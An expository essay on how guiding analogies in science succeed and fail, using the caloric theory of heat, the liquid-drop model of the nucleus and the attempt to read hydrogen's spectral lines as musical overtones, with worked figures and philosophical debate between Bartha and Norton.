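# Recognizing when a guiding scientific analogy has stopped being useful

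## What a guiding analogy is and what counts as its failure

In science, a guiding analogy is a comparison with a better-known system that determines, over years, which questions scientists in a field ask and which answers they expect. Heat is a well-documented case. In the early nineteenth century, the prevailing theory held that heat was caloric, a weightless fluid that flowed from hot bodies into cold ones and could not be created or destroyed. Physicists who used this theory asked how much caloric a body contained and where it went, and they expected the amounts to balance, as amounts of water do. The science of heat engines began with this theory, but by the early 1850s the people who had taken that science furthest had given up the idea of a fluid. Judging such an episode requires first working out what it means for a comparison to fail, which is less obvious than it seems, and then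 asking what signs could have warned people at the time that the comparison was no longer a reliable guide.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) calls this long-running role "programmatic". While it lasts, the analogy makes some conjectures seem plausible, but it also limits discovery by steering researchers in some directions and away from others. Not all guiding analogies fail. Descartes's pairing of geometry with algebra in 1637 gave mathematicians systematic methods for problems they had long recognized as alike, and they never had to abandon the analogy.

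### Heat and water in two columns

The familiar system that scientists borrow from is the source, and the system they want to understand is the target. In a 1966 book on models and analogies, the philosopher Mary Hesse set the two side by side in columns. Her simplest example, reproduced in *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015), compares the Earth with the Moon. Known similarities, such as their spherical shape, make up the positive analogy. Known differences, such as the Moon's lack of an atmosphere, make up the negative analogy. Open questions make up the neutral analogy; the imagined user of the table does not know whether the Moon, like the Earth, has humans.

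Here is the same kind of table for heat, filled in as a physicist might have done it in 1824.

| Source: water falling past a wheel | Target: heat passing through an engine | Standing in 1824 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs from a higher level to a lower one | Passes from a hotter body to a colder one | Positive |
| Can drive a wheel on the way down | Can drive a piston on the way | Positive |
| Has weight | Has no weight | Negative |
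| Work is exactly proportional to the height of the fall | Work may or may not be proportional to the difference in temperature | Neutral |
| All the water that enters at the top leaves at the bottom | All the heat that enters from the furnace leaves to the cold body | Counted as positive, wrongly |

Each row shows what Hesse called a horizontal relation, a likeness or difference between the two systems. Each column shows vertical relations, the causal or mathematical links between features inside one system. In the water column, the important link runs from the last row to the second. A wheel uses up no water, so its work can only come from the water's change of level. Applying that link to heat leads to the half-right conclusion that an engine uses up no heat and that its work comes entirely from the passage of heat from hot to cold.

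### What the fluid gave Carnot

Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, wanted to know how much work a given quantity of heat could produce, and whether alcohol vapor or air would do better than steam. In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824), he concluded that the most work any engine can produce from a given quantity of heat depends only on the temperatures of the hot body and the cold body.

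Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, sets out the reasoning. An ideal engine can run equally well in either direction. If it yields 50 units of work for every 100 units of caloric that it lets down from the hot body to the cold one, then running it backward takes 50 units of work and lifts 100 units of caloric back up. A better engine that got 60 units of work from the same 100 units of caloric could drive the ideal engine backward. All the caloric would return to the hot body, and 10 units of work would be left over, with nothing used up to produce them. Carnot held that to be impossible, so no better engine can exist, whatever it runs on.

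This argument depends heavily on caloric, but no part of it requires a waterfall. Norton calls the belief in a conserved fluid a "fortuitous error". A modern beginner would naturally suppose that the best engine turns all its heat into work, and would then have no reason to think about the cold body. Carnot believed that heat could not be used up, so he had to attribute the work to the heat's movement, which required a cold body for the heat to move to.

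Accounts differ on how much the waterfall helped Carnot. On Norton's reading, Carnot introduced it after the proof, as an illustration, and the idea of a reversible engine came more from the work of his father, Lazare Carnot, on the efficiency of ordinary machines. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993), in *The shift from metaphor to analogy in Western science*, give the waterfall a larger role. They list Carnot's correspondences (difference of level with difference of temperature, quantity of water with quantity of caloric) and point out that he then used the analogy to pose a new question about heat. A waterfall's power is exactly proportional to its height, and Carnot asked whether the same holds for heat, so that a fall from 100 to 50 degrees would yield as much work as a fall from 50 to zero. The two accounts are compatible. The waterfall probably did little for the proof, but it did lead Carnot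 to the question in the neutral row of the table, and a guiding analogy is useful largely because it raises such questions.

### What the fluid got wrong

Heat is not conserved. Joule's *On the Mechanical Equivalent of Heat* (1845) describes a can of water with a paddle wheel inside, turned by falling weights. The water grew warmer. Joule calculated that warming a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit took as much work as an 890-pound weight does in falling one foot. (The modern figure is about 778 pounds.) Young (2015) credits Joule with the major part in establishing the conservation of energy, through experiments that continued during the 1840s and ended with the detailed paddle-wheel measurements of 1850.

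The German physicist Rudolf Clausius saw most clearly how much of Carnot's theory this damaged. In *On the Moving Force of Heat*, he argued that if nothing can reduce the quantity of heat, then nothing can increase it either, yet friction plainly does. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had faced the same difficulties in 1849 and kept Carnot's assumption for the time being, since giving it up seemed to mean rebuilding the whole theory of heat. Clausius replied in 1850 that the damage was much smaller. Joule's results conflicted only with Carnot's addition to his principle, "no heat is lost". When an engine does work, some of the heat can become work while the rest passes to the cold body. Smith, a historian who worked through the Thomson papers, confirms that Clausius was answering Thomson's 1849 paper and that Thomson knew of the answer when he published again in 1851. By then Thomson had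 changed his mind, and *On the Dynamical Theory of Heat* treats it as established that heat is not a substance. Thomson also remarked that Clausius and the Scottish engineer William Rankine had reasoned much as Carnot did, but from an axiom contrary to Carnot's.

Numbers show what changed and what did not. Take an engine that draws 100 joules of heat from a body at 600 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and discharges to a body at 300 kelvin. In its modern form Carnot's limit is

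maximum work = heat taken in × (1 − cold temperature ÷ hot temperature).

Here that is 100 × (1 − 300/600), or 50 joules. The other 50 joules go to the cold body. If heat were a conserved fluid, the cold body would receive all 100 joules, and the engine would put out 150 joules for every 100 it took in.

So the limit on an engine's efficiency still held after physicists stopped treating heat as a fluid, but it needed a new justification. The supposed better engine takes in 100 joules of heat, turns 60 into work and discharges 40. It uses 50 joules of that work to drive the ideal engine backward, which takes 50 joules of heat from the cold body and delivers 100 to the hot one. Ten joules of work are again left over, but this time the cold body has lost 10 joules of heat, so the energy balances. The ban on getting work from nothing therefore no longer rules out the better engine. As Norton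 recounts, Thomson found that the repaired theory needed a second, independent law. In one version, an engine can never turn heat wholly into work and must always discharge some of it at the lower temperature.

The false picture worked as well as it did because something does pass through an ideal engine undiminished, the quantity that Clausius later named entropy. Dividing each quantity of heat by the temperature at which it passes gives 100/600 going in and 50/300 coming out, both one sixth of a joule per kelvin. Multiplying that sixth by the fall of 300 kelvin gives the 50 joules of work, so for a given amount of entropy, work is exactly proportional to the temperature drop, as it is to height for a given amount of water. This proportion fails for a given amount of heat. For every 100 joules drawn in at the top, a fall from 100 to 50 degrees Celsius yields at most 13.4 joules of work,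 while a fall from 50 to zero yields up to 15.5. Even entropy is a poor match for a fluid, since friction and conduction create more of it, but Carnot's waterfall was closer to the truth than the statement "heat is not a substance" would suggest.

### Things that resemble a guiding analogy

Teachers tell beginners to think of electricity as water flowing through pipes, an example that Gentner and Jeziorski mention. The teacher already knows how circuits behave and can correct the analogy where it misleads. When a teaching analogy fails, a student gets a question wrong, but the direction of research in the field doesn't change.

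A single argument from analogy has a narrower aim than a guiding analogy. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets resemble the Earth in circling the Sun, turning on an axis and in some cases having moons, and concluded that they might well have inhabitants. One can accept or reject that inference on its own. According to Bartha, the terms of an individual argument need to keep the same meaning, whereas an analogy that guides research for decades changes as the concepts around it change. A guiding analogy may generate dozens of individual arguments, some good and some bad, and a single bad one is not enough to discredit it.

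According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniela Bailer-Jones distinguishes analogies, which are judged by the likeness between source and target, from models, which are judged by how well they interpret the data on a phenomenon. Many models start from an analogy but can later be used without it. For example, someone who has never heard of caloric can still calculate Carnot's limit on the efficiency of a heat engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin.

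Guiding analogies are hardest to distinguish from metaphors. Bartha gives "Heat is a fluid" as an example of a metaphor, and he allows that analogies in their guiding role behave like metaphors, as striking images that shape how people see the phenomena. Gentner and Jeziorski treat analogy as a kind of metaphor that matches relations and ignores surface features. In practice, the difference is whether someone has written out which features of one domain correspond to which features of the other. "Heat is a fluid" leaves open which properties of fluids the speaker means, while Carnot's version named the level, the quantity and the fall, so people could test particular claims.

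### Four things that "failure" can mean

An analogy may have been false from the start. Heat was never a conserved substance, and Joule's paddle wheel experiment revealed this. Such evidence can arrive late, and there may be little sign of a problem in the analogy before it does. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton lists the heat fluid among the analogies that misled, and observes that it looks quite strong until one considers facts that experimenters had yet to discover.

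An analogy may also hold within a range and break down outside it. When a kilogram of water at 80 degrees is mixed with a kilogram at 20, the mixture settles at about 50, as if a fixed amount of fluid had spread evenly through it. Nobody does work on the water or gets work out of it, and under that condition treating heat as a conserved fluid gives correct answers. Carnot could say in good faith that experiments with calorimeters, the vessels in which physicists measured heat, had confirmed the conservation of caloric, because within the range that calorimeters cover, they had. This kind of failure overlaps with being false everywhere, and which one applies depends on the claim at issue. The claim that heat is a substance is false everywhere, but the claim that the quantity of heat stays the same is true of mixing and false of engines.

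A sound analogy can also stop yielding new ideas. A waterwheel has only so many features, and Carnot used most of them. Once physicists had settled how work depends on temperature, the neutral part of the table was nearly empty, and further study of waterwheels was unlikely to teach them much about heat. That is a reason to look for ideas elsewhere, though it doesn't make the analogy's earlier contributions less valuable.

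Finally, direct knowledge of the target may replace the analogy. In 1769 Joseph Priestley correctly proposed that electric charges attract and repel with a force that falls off as the square of the distance. He had noticed that a hollow charged shell exerts no electrical influence inside itself, just as a hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravity inside itself. The analogy still holds, but after Charles-Augustin de Coulomb measured the force between charges in the 1780s, physicists no longer needed gravity as evidence about electricity.

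People who say that an analogy "failed" often don't distinguish between kinds of failure that call for different responses. A false claim has to be dropped, but an analogy with a limited range needs only a statement of its limits, and one that measurement has superseded can stay in the textbook. Thomson feared he would have to throw out more or less all of Carnot's work because heat is not a fluid, which would have been a serious mistake.

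An analogy's usefulness therefore depends on its purpose. Carnot wanted to find the most work that an engine can do, and for that the fluid theory only had to be right about the direction in which heat moves and the need for a cold body, which it was. An engineer who used the same theory to work out how much heat a condenser must carry away from the ideal engine above would have planned for 100 joules when only 50 arrive. The error would have been much smaller for real engines in the 1820s. By the figures Carnot used, the best steam engines in Cornwall turned about 6.5 percent of the heat of their coal into work, so the heat missing from the condenser was only a few percent, hard to distinguish from the heat lost through leaks and in the hot gases going up the chimney.

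## Whether general rules can tell a sound analogy from a misleading one

A list of warning signs is useful only if misleading analogies share features that people can notice in time. Philosophers of science disagree about whether they do. Paul Bartha thinks a scientist can grade an argument from analogy in advance by asking how the source works and whether anything known about the target conflicts with the analogy. John Norton thinks no general rule can do this, and that each analogy depends on a particular fact that only experiment can establish. The comparison of an atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid is a good test of both views, because physicists have used it since 1928 and it has led them to both correct and incorrect conclusions.

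### Bartha's two conditions

Bartha proposes an articulation model with two conditions. The first, prior association, requires anyone using an analogy to state the vertical relation in the source, meaning which features depend on which and why. The second, potential for generalization, requires that there be no compelling reason to think the same relation could not hold in the target.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, applies the method to a piece of geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, of all boxes whose edges have a given total length, the cube might have the largest volume. Counting the likenesses between rectangles and boxes would be no help here, so Bartha starts from a proof of the fact about rectangles. If two neighboring sides add up to a constant c, and one of them has length x, the area is x(c −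 x), which is largest when x is half of c. The proof needs a formula for the perimeter, a formula for the area and a rule for finding where a quantity reaches its maximum. Boxes have a counterpart to each, so the conjecture about cubes is worth taking seriously. (It is also true.)

In general, Bartha requires that at least one of the features the vertical relation depends on have a known counterpart in the target, and that none of them be known to be missing there. Other differences don't matter. Mary Hesse's earlier rule, which allowed no essential difference between source and target, was stricter. Read broadly, it would rule out the argument about boxes, since solids differ from flat figures in many basic ways.

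An argument that meets both conditions shows only that its conclusion deserves investigation. Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to passing an initial screening, and distinguishes it from estimating how probable the conclusion is. Bartha accepts that the criteria are fallible, since the screening depends on what people know at the time and false analogies can pass it. The caloric analogy would have passed in 1824, when physicists still counted the conservation of heat as a known likeness.

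### Norton's objection

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton argues that warnings against false analogy help only people who already know which analogies are false. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon grow and merge with the advancing sunlight. Sunrise on Earth likewise reaches the peaks before the plains, so he correctly inferred that the Moon has mountains. The Moon's broad depressions resemble seabeds just as closely, but they hold no water. A rule that requires a causal link between features of the source, here Earth, can't separate these cases, because water is as closely linked to seas as mountains are to shadows. Philosophers can add conditions to exclude the lunar seas, but Norton expects each addition to face new counterexamples, and applying the rules will always require judgment at some step they leave open.

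Norton wants scientists to look instead for what he calls the fact of analogy, a definite property that the source and target share. Engineers, for example, use the friction between a flowing gas and the wall of a tube to estimate how fast heat passes between them, assuming that the same process carries both momentum and heat. They express this assumption as f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St, the Stanton number, measures heat transfer. Engineers test the analogy by measuring both sides of the equation, which roughly agree for gases in turbulent flow but disagree for liquids and for smooth flow. They probably could not have learned where the analogy holds by counting likenesses and differences.

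Bartha agrees that there is no universal rule, but thinks Norton concludes too much from this. One of his complaints is that Norton faults the articulation model for not being a formal logic that works for any subject matter, though Bartha never offered it as one. He adds that Norton's own theory falls short of the same standard, because it has no procedure for finding the relevant fact.

Bartha's main criticism is that Norton's account fits only some analogies. Galileo already knew how light and shadow behave, so he could use the shared fact as a premise. With the rectangles and boxes, the shared fact is a general theorem covering any number of dimensions, which mathematicians reach only after they have used the analogy. Archaeologists who interpret ancient rock art by the practices of the San people of southern Africa can't state any precise law that covers both. Norton's account would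 therefore give these mathematicians and archaeologists little guidance when they need it.

Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, accepted most of this but held to the central claim. The material theory concerns what makes an inference good and was never meant to describe how scientists find good ones. Norton allowed that partial rules of the kind Bartha wants could be quite useful in practice. But if the supposed shared fact is false, the inference was a fallacy, however reasonable it seemed.

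Norton's and Bartha's positions are closer than they sound, because they apply at different times. We can reach Norton's verdict once the facts are known, while Bartha's conditions are for deciding what to investigate before then. To notice that an analogy is going wrong while it is still guiding research, we need something like Bartha's conditions, even though they can't establish whether the analogy is sound.

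### A model that fitted badly at first

In *An Act of Creation*, Stuewer (2013) traces the liquid drop model to George Gamow, a Russian physicist at Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. Gamow pictured the nucleus as a collection of alpha particles, the clusters that some radioactive elements emit, held in by something like surface tension. Physicists had little to check this against. In *Glimpses at the history of the nuclear structure theory*, Jensen (1963) recalled that before 1932 they had a chart of stable isotopes, some rather inaccurate masses, a few other measurements and an estimate of the nucleus's radius.

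By 1930 Gamow had calculated how the energy of a nucleus should vary with its size. The curve had the right general shape but matched the measured masses only for the lighter elements. Physicists then believed that nuclei contained electrons, and when Gamow tried to include them he ran into a paradox he couldn't resolve. He turned to other work, but other physicists took up the model. Ernest Rutherford called it "admittedly imperfect and speculative" but of much interest.

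In *Of Water Drops and Atomic Nuclei*, Nyrup argues that an analogy can make a hypothesis worth pursuing without making it likely to be true. An earlier paper on the same case, *A Pursuit Worthiness Account of Analogies in Science*, explains this through the expected value of pursuing a hypothesis, which depends on how probable the hypothesis is, what scientists would gain by learning that it is true or false, how likely they are to get reliable evidence, and what resources the work requires. Suppose a correct explanation of nuclear masses is worth 100 units and a failed attempt is worth nothing. A purpose-built theory with a 30 percent chance of success that requires resources worth 28 units has an expected value of 2. A borrowed theory with a 10 percent chance that requires 3 units has an expected value of 7, so it is the better one to try first, even though it is less likely to be right.

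On this account, the drop appealed to physicists because they already understood the physics of drops. They could adapt an existing way of modeling surface tension and vibration, and they would understand the resulting explanation if it worked. Nyrup rejects another possible motive in this case, the hope of explaining drops and nuclei with one theory, because nobody expected water and nuclei to obey the same detailed laws.

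This explains why it was reasonable to continue after 1930 despite the poor fit. It also means that an analogy's popularity is weak evidence for its truth, since a field may adopt one mainly because the mathematics is already available.

### What the drop explained

The discovery of the neutron in 1932 gave physicists the right ingredients. Werner Heisenberg rebuilt the calculation with protons and neutrons (together called nucleons) in place of alpha particles and electrons, and in 1935 Heisenberg's student Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker produced the formula that physicists still use in modified form. It gives the binding energy of a nucleus, which is the energy needed to pull all its nucleons apart. For a nucleus with Z protons, N neutrons and A nucleons in all, one common textbook version is

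binding energy = 15.75A − 17.8A^(2/3) − 0.711Z²/A^(1/3) − 23.7(N − Z)²/A + pairing.

The unit is the MeV, a million electronvolts; a chemical reaction typically releases a few electronvolts per molecule. The terms work as follows.

- **Volume.** A molecule in water attracts only its near neighbors, so evaporating twice as much water takes twice the energy. Nuclear attraction also has a short range, and the main term is proportional to A.
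- **Surface.** Nucleons at the surface have fewer neighbors to hold them. The surface area of a sphere grows as the two-thirds power of its volume, hence A^(2/3).
- **Electrical repulsion.** Protons repel one another. The number of pairs grows roughly as Z², and the distance between them grows with the radius, as A^(1/3).
- **Neutron excess.** No two identical nucleons can occupy the same quantum state. When neutrons outnumber protons, the surplus must go into states of higher energy, which weakens the binding.
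- **Pairing.** Nucleons of the same kind bind slightly better in pairs. The term is 11.18/√A when Z and N are both even, the negative of that when both are odd, and zero otherwise.

Only the volume and surface terms come from an ordinary drop. The electrical repulsion term requires a charged drop, and the last two terms come from quantum physics and have no counterpart in water. Physicists chose the coefficients to fit measured masses, so good agreement for one nucleus proves little. The formula's achievement is to come close for nuclei of nearly every size with only a handful of coefficients.

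Uranium-238 is an ordinary nucleus for this purpose, while lead-208 has "magic" numbers (explained below) of both protons and neutrons. All figures are in MeV, and the totals are sums of unrounded terms.

| Term | Uranium-238 (92 protons, 146 neutrons) | Lead-208 (82 protons, 126 neutrons) |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | +3,748.5 | +3,276.0 |
| Surface | −683.6 | −624.9 |
| Electrical repulsion | −971.1 | −806.9 |
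| Neutron excess | −290.4 | −220.6 |
| Pairing | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Calculated binding energy | 1,804.2 | 1,624.4 |
| Measured binding energy | 1,801.7 | 1,636.4 |
| Measured minus calculated | −2.5 | +12.0 |

The formula is within 1 percent for both, but its error is almost five times as large for lead, which holds together more tightly than the drop model predicts.

### Fission

Heisenberg and Weizsäcker used the liquid drop to calculate nuclear masses, while Bohr used it from 1936 to think about collisions. In his picture, a neutron that enters a nucleus quickly shares its energy among the nucleons, as heat spreads through a liquid, and later a particle "evaporates". He expected harder impacts to knock out one particle, then several, until at very high energies the whole nucleus exploded. A drop can also split in two, but Bohr did not consider this. According to Stuewer, Bohr was interested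 in reactions and never took in the mass calculations, which showed how closely surface tension and electrical repulsion balance in a heavy nucleus.

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported finding barium, a medium-weight element, after bombarding uranium with neutrons. Lise Meitner, who had worked with Hahn in Berlin, had the mass curve "pretty well in her head". Her nephew Otto Frisch worked at Bohr's institute and had drawn the pictures for Bohr's lectures. On a walk in Sweden, they combined what they knew. Meitner estimated that splitting a uranium nucleus would release about 200 MeV, and Frisch calculated about the same energy from the repulsion between two touching fragments. Bohr exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" when Frisch told him in January.

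The formula above shows where the energy comes from. Two equal halves of a uranium-238 nucleus have more surface than the whole, and creating that extra surface takes 178 MeV. But splitting the charge between two separate pieces reduces the electrical energy by 359 MeV. The other terms hardly change, so about 181 MeV is released.

Bohr and Wheeler (1939), in *The Mechanism of Nuclear Fission*, turned the idea into a quantitative theory of how much energy it takes to trigger fission in different nuclei, and its results agreed reasonably well with experiment. The same reasoning sets a limit on stability. A slight stretch raises a drop's surface energy and lowers its electrical energy, so the drop becomes unstable once its electrical energy is more than twice its surface energy. A standard textbook by John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf, which Norton discusses, puts this limit at Z²/A = 42.2. Uranium-238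 has a value of about 35.6, close enough that a modest disturbance might be expected to break it. However, the limit depends on the fitted coefficients, and the ones used in the table would put it at about 50. Physicists traditionally cite uranium's closeness to the limit as a great success, but the agreement on energy is better evidence, because Meitner and Frisch reached the same figure by different routes.

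### Magic numbers

By the early 1930s physicists had noticed that nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons were unusually stable. The full list of these magic numbers is 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. According to Bonolis's *Prof. Dr. J. Hans Daniel Jensen*, the evidence came from experiments on stability and from the abundance of the elements. Mass measurements helped less for heavy nuclei. Francis Aston's 1927 mass spectrograph was accurate to about one part in 10,000, or nearly 20 MeV for lead, which is more than the 12 MeV by which lead-208 departs from the mass formula.

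No number of molecules is special in a liquid drop, so adding a molecule to a drop of 126 is much like adding one to a drop of 125. But removing a neutron from lead-208, which has 126 neutrons, takes 7.4 MeV, while removing the 127th neutron from lead-209 takes only 3.9 MeV. The drop formula gives 6.9 and 5.2 MeV. Its pairing term accounts for part of the difference, but the measured difference is about twice the predicted one.

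Electrons in atoms show a similar pattern. They fill shells, and an atom with a full shell is especially stable. According to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for 1963, Walter Elsasser and others tried early on to explain the magic numbers in the same way, with each nucleon moving in its own orbit through a common field of force. This worked for light nuclei but accounted for only the first three magic numbers, and "for many years another model dominated". In August 1948, Maria Goeppert Mayer published convincing evidence for the higher numbers but did not yet explain their sequence. A popular account, Bibliotheca Alexandrina's *Maria Goeppert–Mayer*, suggests that she was less attached to the liquid-drop model because she had less formal training in nuclear physics.

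The explanation came after Enrico Fermi asked Goeppert Mayer whether there was any sign of spin-orbit coupling, an effect that makes a particle's energy depend on whether its spin points the same way as its orbital motion. In a simple bowl-shaped field of force, full shells occur at 2, 8, 20, 40, 70 and 112 nucleons. If the coupling is strong, the nucleons in each shell with the most orbital motion and with spin aligned to it drop in energy and fill right after the shell below. These groups hold 8, 10, 12 and 14 nucleons, so full shells occur at 28 (20 + 8), 50 (40 + 10), 82 (70 + 12) and 126 (112 + 14). Otto Haxel, Hans Jensen and Hans Suess reached the same model independently in 1949.

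Shell structure seems incompatible with a liquid, because molecules in a drop constantly jostle their neighbors, while nucleons in shells move almost freely. Nucleons can do this because of the Pauli exclusion principle, which also produces the neutron-excess term. A collision would have to send both nucleons into vacant states, and in an undisturbed nucleus the states within reach are already full.

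Physicists kept both models and used them for different purposes. *Bifurcation and fission in the liquid drop model* (2023) still says the drop model satisfactorily describes gross properties such as the overall trend in binding energy, while *From the liquid drop model to lattice QCD* (2018) notes that it misses the fine features and how nuclei become excited. Many modern calculations of nuclear masses start with the energy of a drop and add a correction for the shells.

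### Using an analogy beyond its tested range

Norton takes the liquid-drop model of the nucleus as support for the material theory. Blatt and Weisskopf listed the ways in which nuclei resemble drops and the ways in which they differ, and suspected that the likeness was "only very superficial". They tested it by calculating the energy levels of a nucleus that vibrated like a drop, rather than by weighing one list against the other. The predicted levels were too widely spaced compared with the observed ones. By the same method, they found that the model predicted the limit for fission well.

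Bartha's conditions are still somewhat useful here if they are applied to each use of the analogy separately. One listed difference was that molecules behave as small localized objects, while nucleons spread out as waves over distances comparable to the gaps between them. This hardly matters for total binding energy, because the relation carried over from the drop depends on short-range attraction, which nuclei have. It might matter a great deal for the energy levels, because these depend on how the nucleons move. A skeptic could have raised this in 1937. Bohr would have had an answer, since slow neutrons set off nuclear reactions so readily that their energy did seem to spread through the whole nucleus. The conditions would have helped physicists find the doubtful step, but not decide who was right.

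That suggests one general signal of breakdown that could warn people at the time, which is the use of an analogy outside its range of validity (the conditions under which people have shown the likeness to hold). People can look for this without knowing whether the analogy is true, by checking whether a new question relies on a vertical relation that nobody has tested in the target. The novelty of the phenomenon is a poor guide. Nobody had seen fission before 1938, but the energy it releases depends on surface tension and electrical repulsion, which the mass calculations had already tested. Predicting excited states by treating the nucleus as a drop required an untested assumption about how nucleons move, even though the states themselves were familiar.

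The signal can give false alarms. In 1947 experimenters found that nuclei absorb gamma rays especially strongly around a certain energy. Physicists explained this as all the protons swinging back and forth against all the neutrons, which is much more like the motion of a liquid than of separate particles in shells. In the early 1950s Aage Bohr and Ben Mottelson combined such collective motions with the shell model. Anyone who had assumed that the liquid-drop analogy applied only to masses and fission would have wrongly ruled out these vibrations.

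A poor fit is no more conclusive than a good one. Gamow's curve missed the heavier elements in 1930, mainly because it assumed the wrong ingredients for the nucleus, and Heisenberg could replace those while keeping the drop. The misfit at the magic numbers looked less serious, at under 1 percent of the binding energy in lead, but no adjustment to the drop could remove it. Tin-132, whose 50 protons and 82 neutrons are both magic numbers, is also more tightly bound than the formula predicts, by 17 MeV. The pattern of these errors was more informative than their size, because errors that collect at particular numbers are a reason to look for structure that the analogy's source lacks, though only the shell model showed what that structure was.

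## Predictions no better than chance: spectral lines as musical overtones

Gamow's liquid-drop analogy was worth keeping in 1930 even though it fitted the nuclear masses badly. By contrast, the analogy between spectral lines and musical overtones gave spectroscopists of the 1870s many matches, but most of them were very weak evidence for it.

A prism spreads the light of a glowing gas into separate bright lines, each with its own wavelength, and every element has its own set. Physicists knew that light is a wave, so they took each line as a sign that something in the gas was vibrating at one frequency. (The shorter the wavelength, the higher the frequency.) A tuning fork was a familiar example from sound. It gives out one pitch, and it also responds when another fork nearby sounds that pitch. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff established that matter emits and absorbs light in much the same way. A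 sodium flame absorbs exactly the yellow light that it emits, as John Landauer's 1898 textbook *Spectrum Analysis* recounts. The astronomer John Herschel, in the lecture *On the Absorption of Light*, used a series of tuning forks to picture how a colored medium passes on light of one color while gradually weakening it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this acoustic analogy as an example of one that directed research for years. Physicists extended it from tuning forks to strings. A stretched string can vibrate as a whole, producing its fundamental note, or in two, three or four parts, producing overtones at exactly two, three or four times the fundamental frequency. If atoms vibrate like strings, the frequencies of an element's lines should stand in whole-number ratios. This is a much narrower claim than that atoms vibrate, because bells vibrate too, but their overtones are generally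 not whole-number multiples of any one frequency. Nobody knew what vibrated in an atom (one proposal was rings of whirling fluid), so physicists guessed from the simplest case, the string.

### Stoney's three lines

The chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran made the first attempt, with nitrogen, in 1869. According to Landauer, the wavelengths were too inaccurate, and the Swedish physicist Robert Thalén could not confirm the result.

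The Irish physicist G. Johnstone Stoney did better in 1871. Hydrogen has four lines in visible light, and Stoney found that the frequencies of three of them are in the ratio 20:27:32. Rydberg's *Recherches sur la constitution des spectres d'émission des éléments chimiques* (1890) gives their wavelengths as 656.2 nanometers (millionths of a millimeter) for the red line, 486.0 for the blue-green and 410.1 for the violet. Multiplying these by 20, 27 and 32 gives 13,124, 13,122 and 13,123. So the three lines could be overtones of a single slow vibration with a wavelength of about 13,100 nanometers, far out in the infrared. Stoney compared this fundamental to a violin string, according to *Tuning the Atoms*, a chapter on the musical background of spectroscopy.

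Stoney (working with Reynolds), Soret and others then extended the search. As late as 1883, the chemist Hartley wrote in *On Homologous Spectra* that there was "evidently" a harmonic relation among the lines of magnesium, zinc, cadmium, aluminum, calcium, strontium and barium.

Two features of hydrogen's spectrum should have made people doubt the analogy. The remaining visible line, at 434.0 nanometers, would be overtone number 30.24, but a string's overtones have only whole numbers. Also, a string that sounds its 20th, 27th and 32nd overtones would normally sound some of the ten others in between, but hydrogen's simple spectrum has no lines at those positions.

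### Schuster's test

Arthur Schuster, a physicist in Manchester, asked how many harmonic ratios would appear if the lines of a spectrum were unrelated. According to Landauer, he found that a spectrum with many lines is likely to contain such ratios by chance.

Some round numbers, which are illustrative and not Schuster's own, show why. If two lines are less than an octave apart, the lower frequency divided by the higher lies between 1/2 and 1. Suppose the measurements are precise enough that a ratio counts as harmonic only if it comes within 0.00005 of a fraction of whole numbers. Each fraction then covers a strip 0.0001 wide in an interval 0.5 wide, so one random pair in 5,000 falls within it. The number of fractions depends on how large the whole numbers may be. The last column is calculated for a spectrum of 50 lines, which contains 1,225 pairs.

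| Largest whole number allowed | Fractions between 1/2 and 1 | Share of unrelated pairs that match | Matches expected among 50 unrelated lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.3% | 4 |
| 32 | 161 | 3.2% | 39 |
| 99 | 1,501 | 30% | 368 |

The problem is far worse for iron, since Hartley remarked that even a modest instrument shows about 1,200 lines in its spectrum, which make 719,400 pairs. If those lines all lay within an octave and were scattered at random, the ratios of more than 2,000 pairs would match fractions with no numerator or denominator above 10. A spectroscopist could therefore fill a paper with simple ratios from iron without providing any evidence about whether iron atoms vibrate like strings.

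The observed matches would have supported the analogy only if they had clearly exceeded the number expected by chance. Landauer judged that Schuster's work left the harmonic theory "no longer tenable". Many facts still suggested to Schuster that the wavelengths in a spectrum were related, but by a law that nobody had found. In *On a New Law Connecting the Periods of Molecular Vibrations* (1896), he wrote that the attempts to detect harmonic ratios had failed.

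### The law behind 20, 27 and 32

Stoney's ratios were not another accident. Hydrogen's four lines make six pairs, and with whole numbers up to 32, about 0.2 matches would be expected by chance. Four pairs match: 20 to 27, 27 to 32, 5 to 8 (which is 20 to 32), and 25 to 28, between the blue-green line and the one Stoney could not place. Hydrogen easily meets the standard that the harmonic theory failed elsewhere.

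Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found the reason in 1885. LibreTexts' *The Hydrogen Spectrum* gives the modern form of Balmer's formula:

frequency = constant × (1/4 − 1/n²), where n = 3, 4, 5 and so on.

Multiplying the bracket by 144 makes it comparable with Stoney's numbers. The last column gives the corresponding measured values, which are each line's measured frequency divided by 1/144 of the constant.

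| n | Wavelength (nanometers) | 1/4 − 1/n² | Parts of 144, by the formula | Parts of 144, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 656.28 | 5/36 | 20 | 20.00 |
| 4 | 486.13 | 3/16 | 27 | 27.00 |
| 5 | 434.05 | 21/100 | 30.24 | 30.24 |
| 6 | 410.17 | 2/9 | 32 | 32.00 |
| 7 | 397.01 | 45/196 | 33.06 | 33.06 |

The whole numbers appear because 144 is 12 squared, so n² divides 144 whenever n divides 12. The result is whole only when n is 3, 4, 6 or 12, and three of those values fall among the first four lines. Had Stoney started with the ultraviolet lines from n = 7 to n = 11, the numbers would have been 33.06, 33.75, 34.22, 34.56 and 34.81, and probably no one would have compared them to musical overtones.

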